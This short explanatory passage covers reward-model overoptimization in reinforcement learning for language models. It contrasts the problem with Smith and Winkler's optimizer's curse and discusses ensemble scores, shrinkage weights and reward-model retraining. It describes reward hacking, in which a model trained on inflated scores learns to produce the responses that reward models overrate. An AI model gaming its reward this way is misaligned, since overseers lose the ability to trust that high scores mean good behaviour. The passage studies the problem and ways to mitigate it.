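Reinforcement learning differs from Smith and Winkler's problem because the language model keeps producing new responses. Overrating a rock formation doesn't change it, but a language model trained on inflated scores will write more of the responses that earn them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how training against an ensemble's average score quickly finds responses that some of its members score too highly. The distribution of errors therefore changes during training, and a shrinkage weight measured beforehand may soon be wrong. Developers can collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model as the responses change. In Gao and colleagues' simplified model, more rounds of retraining reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses, but not the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.
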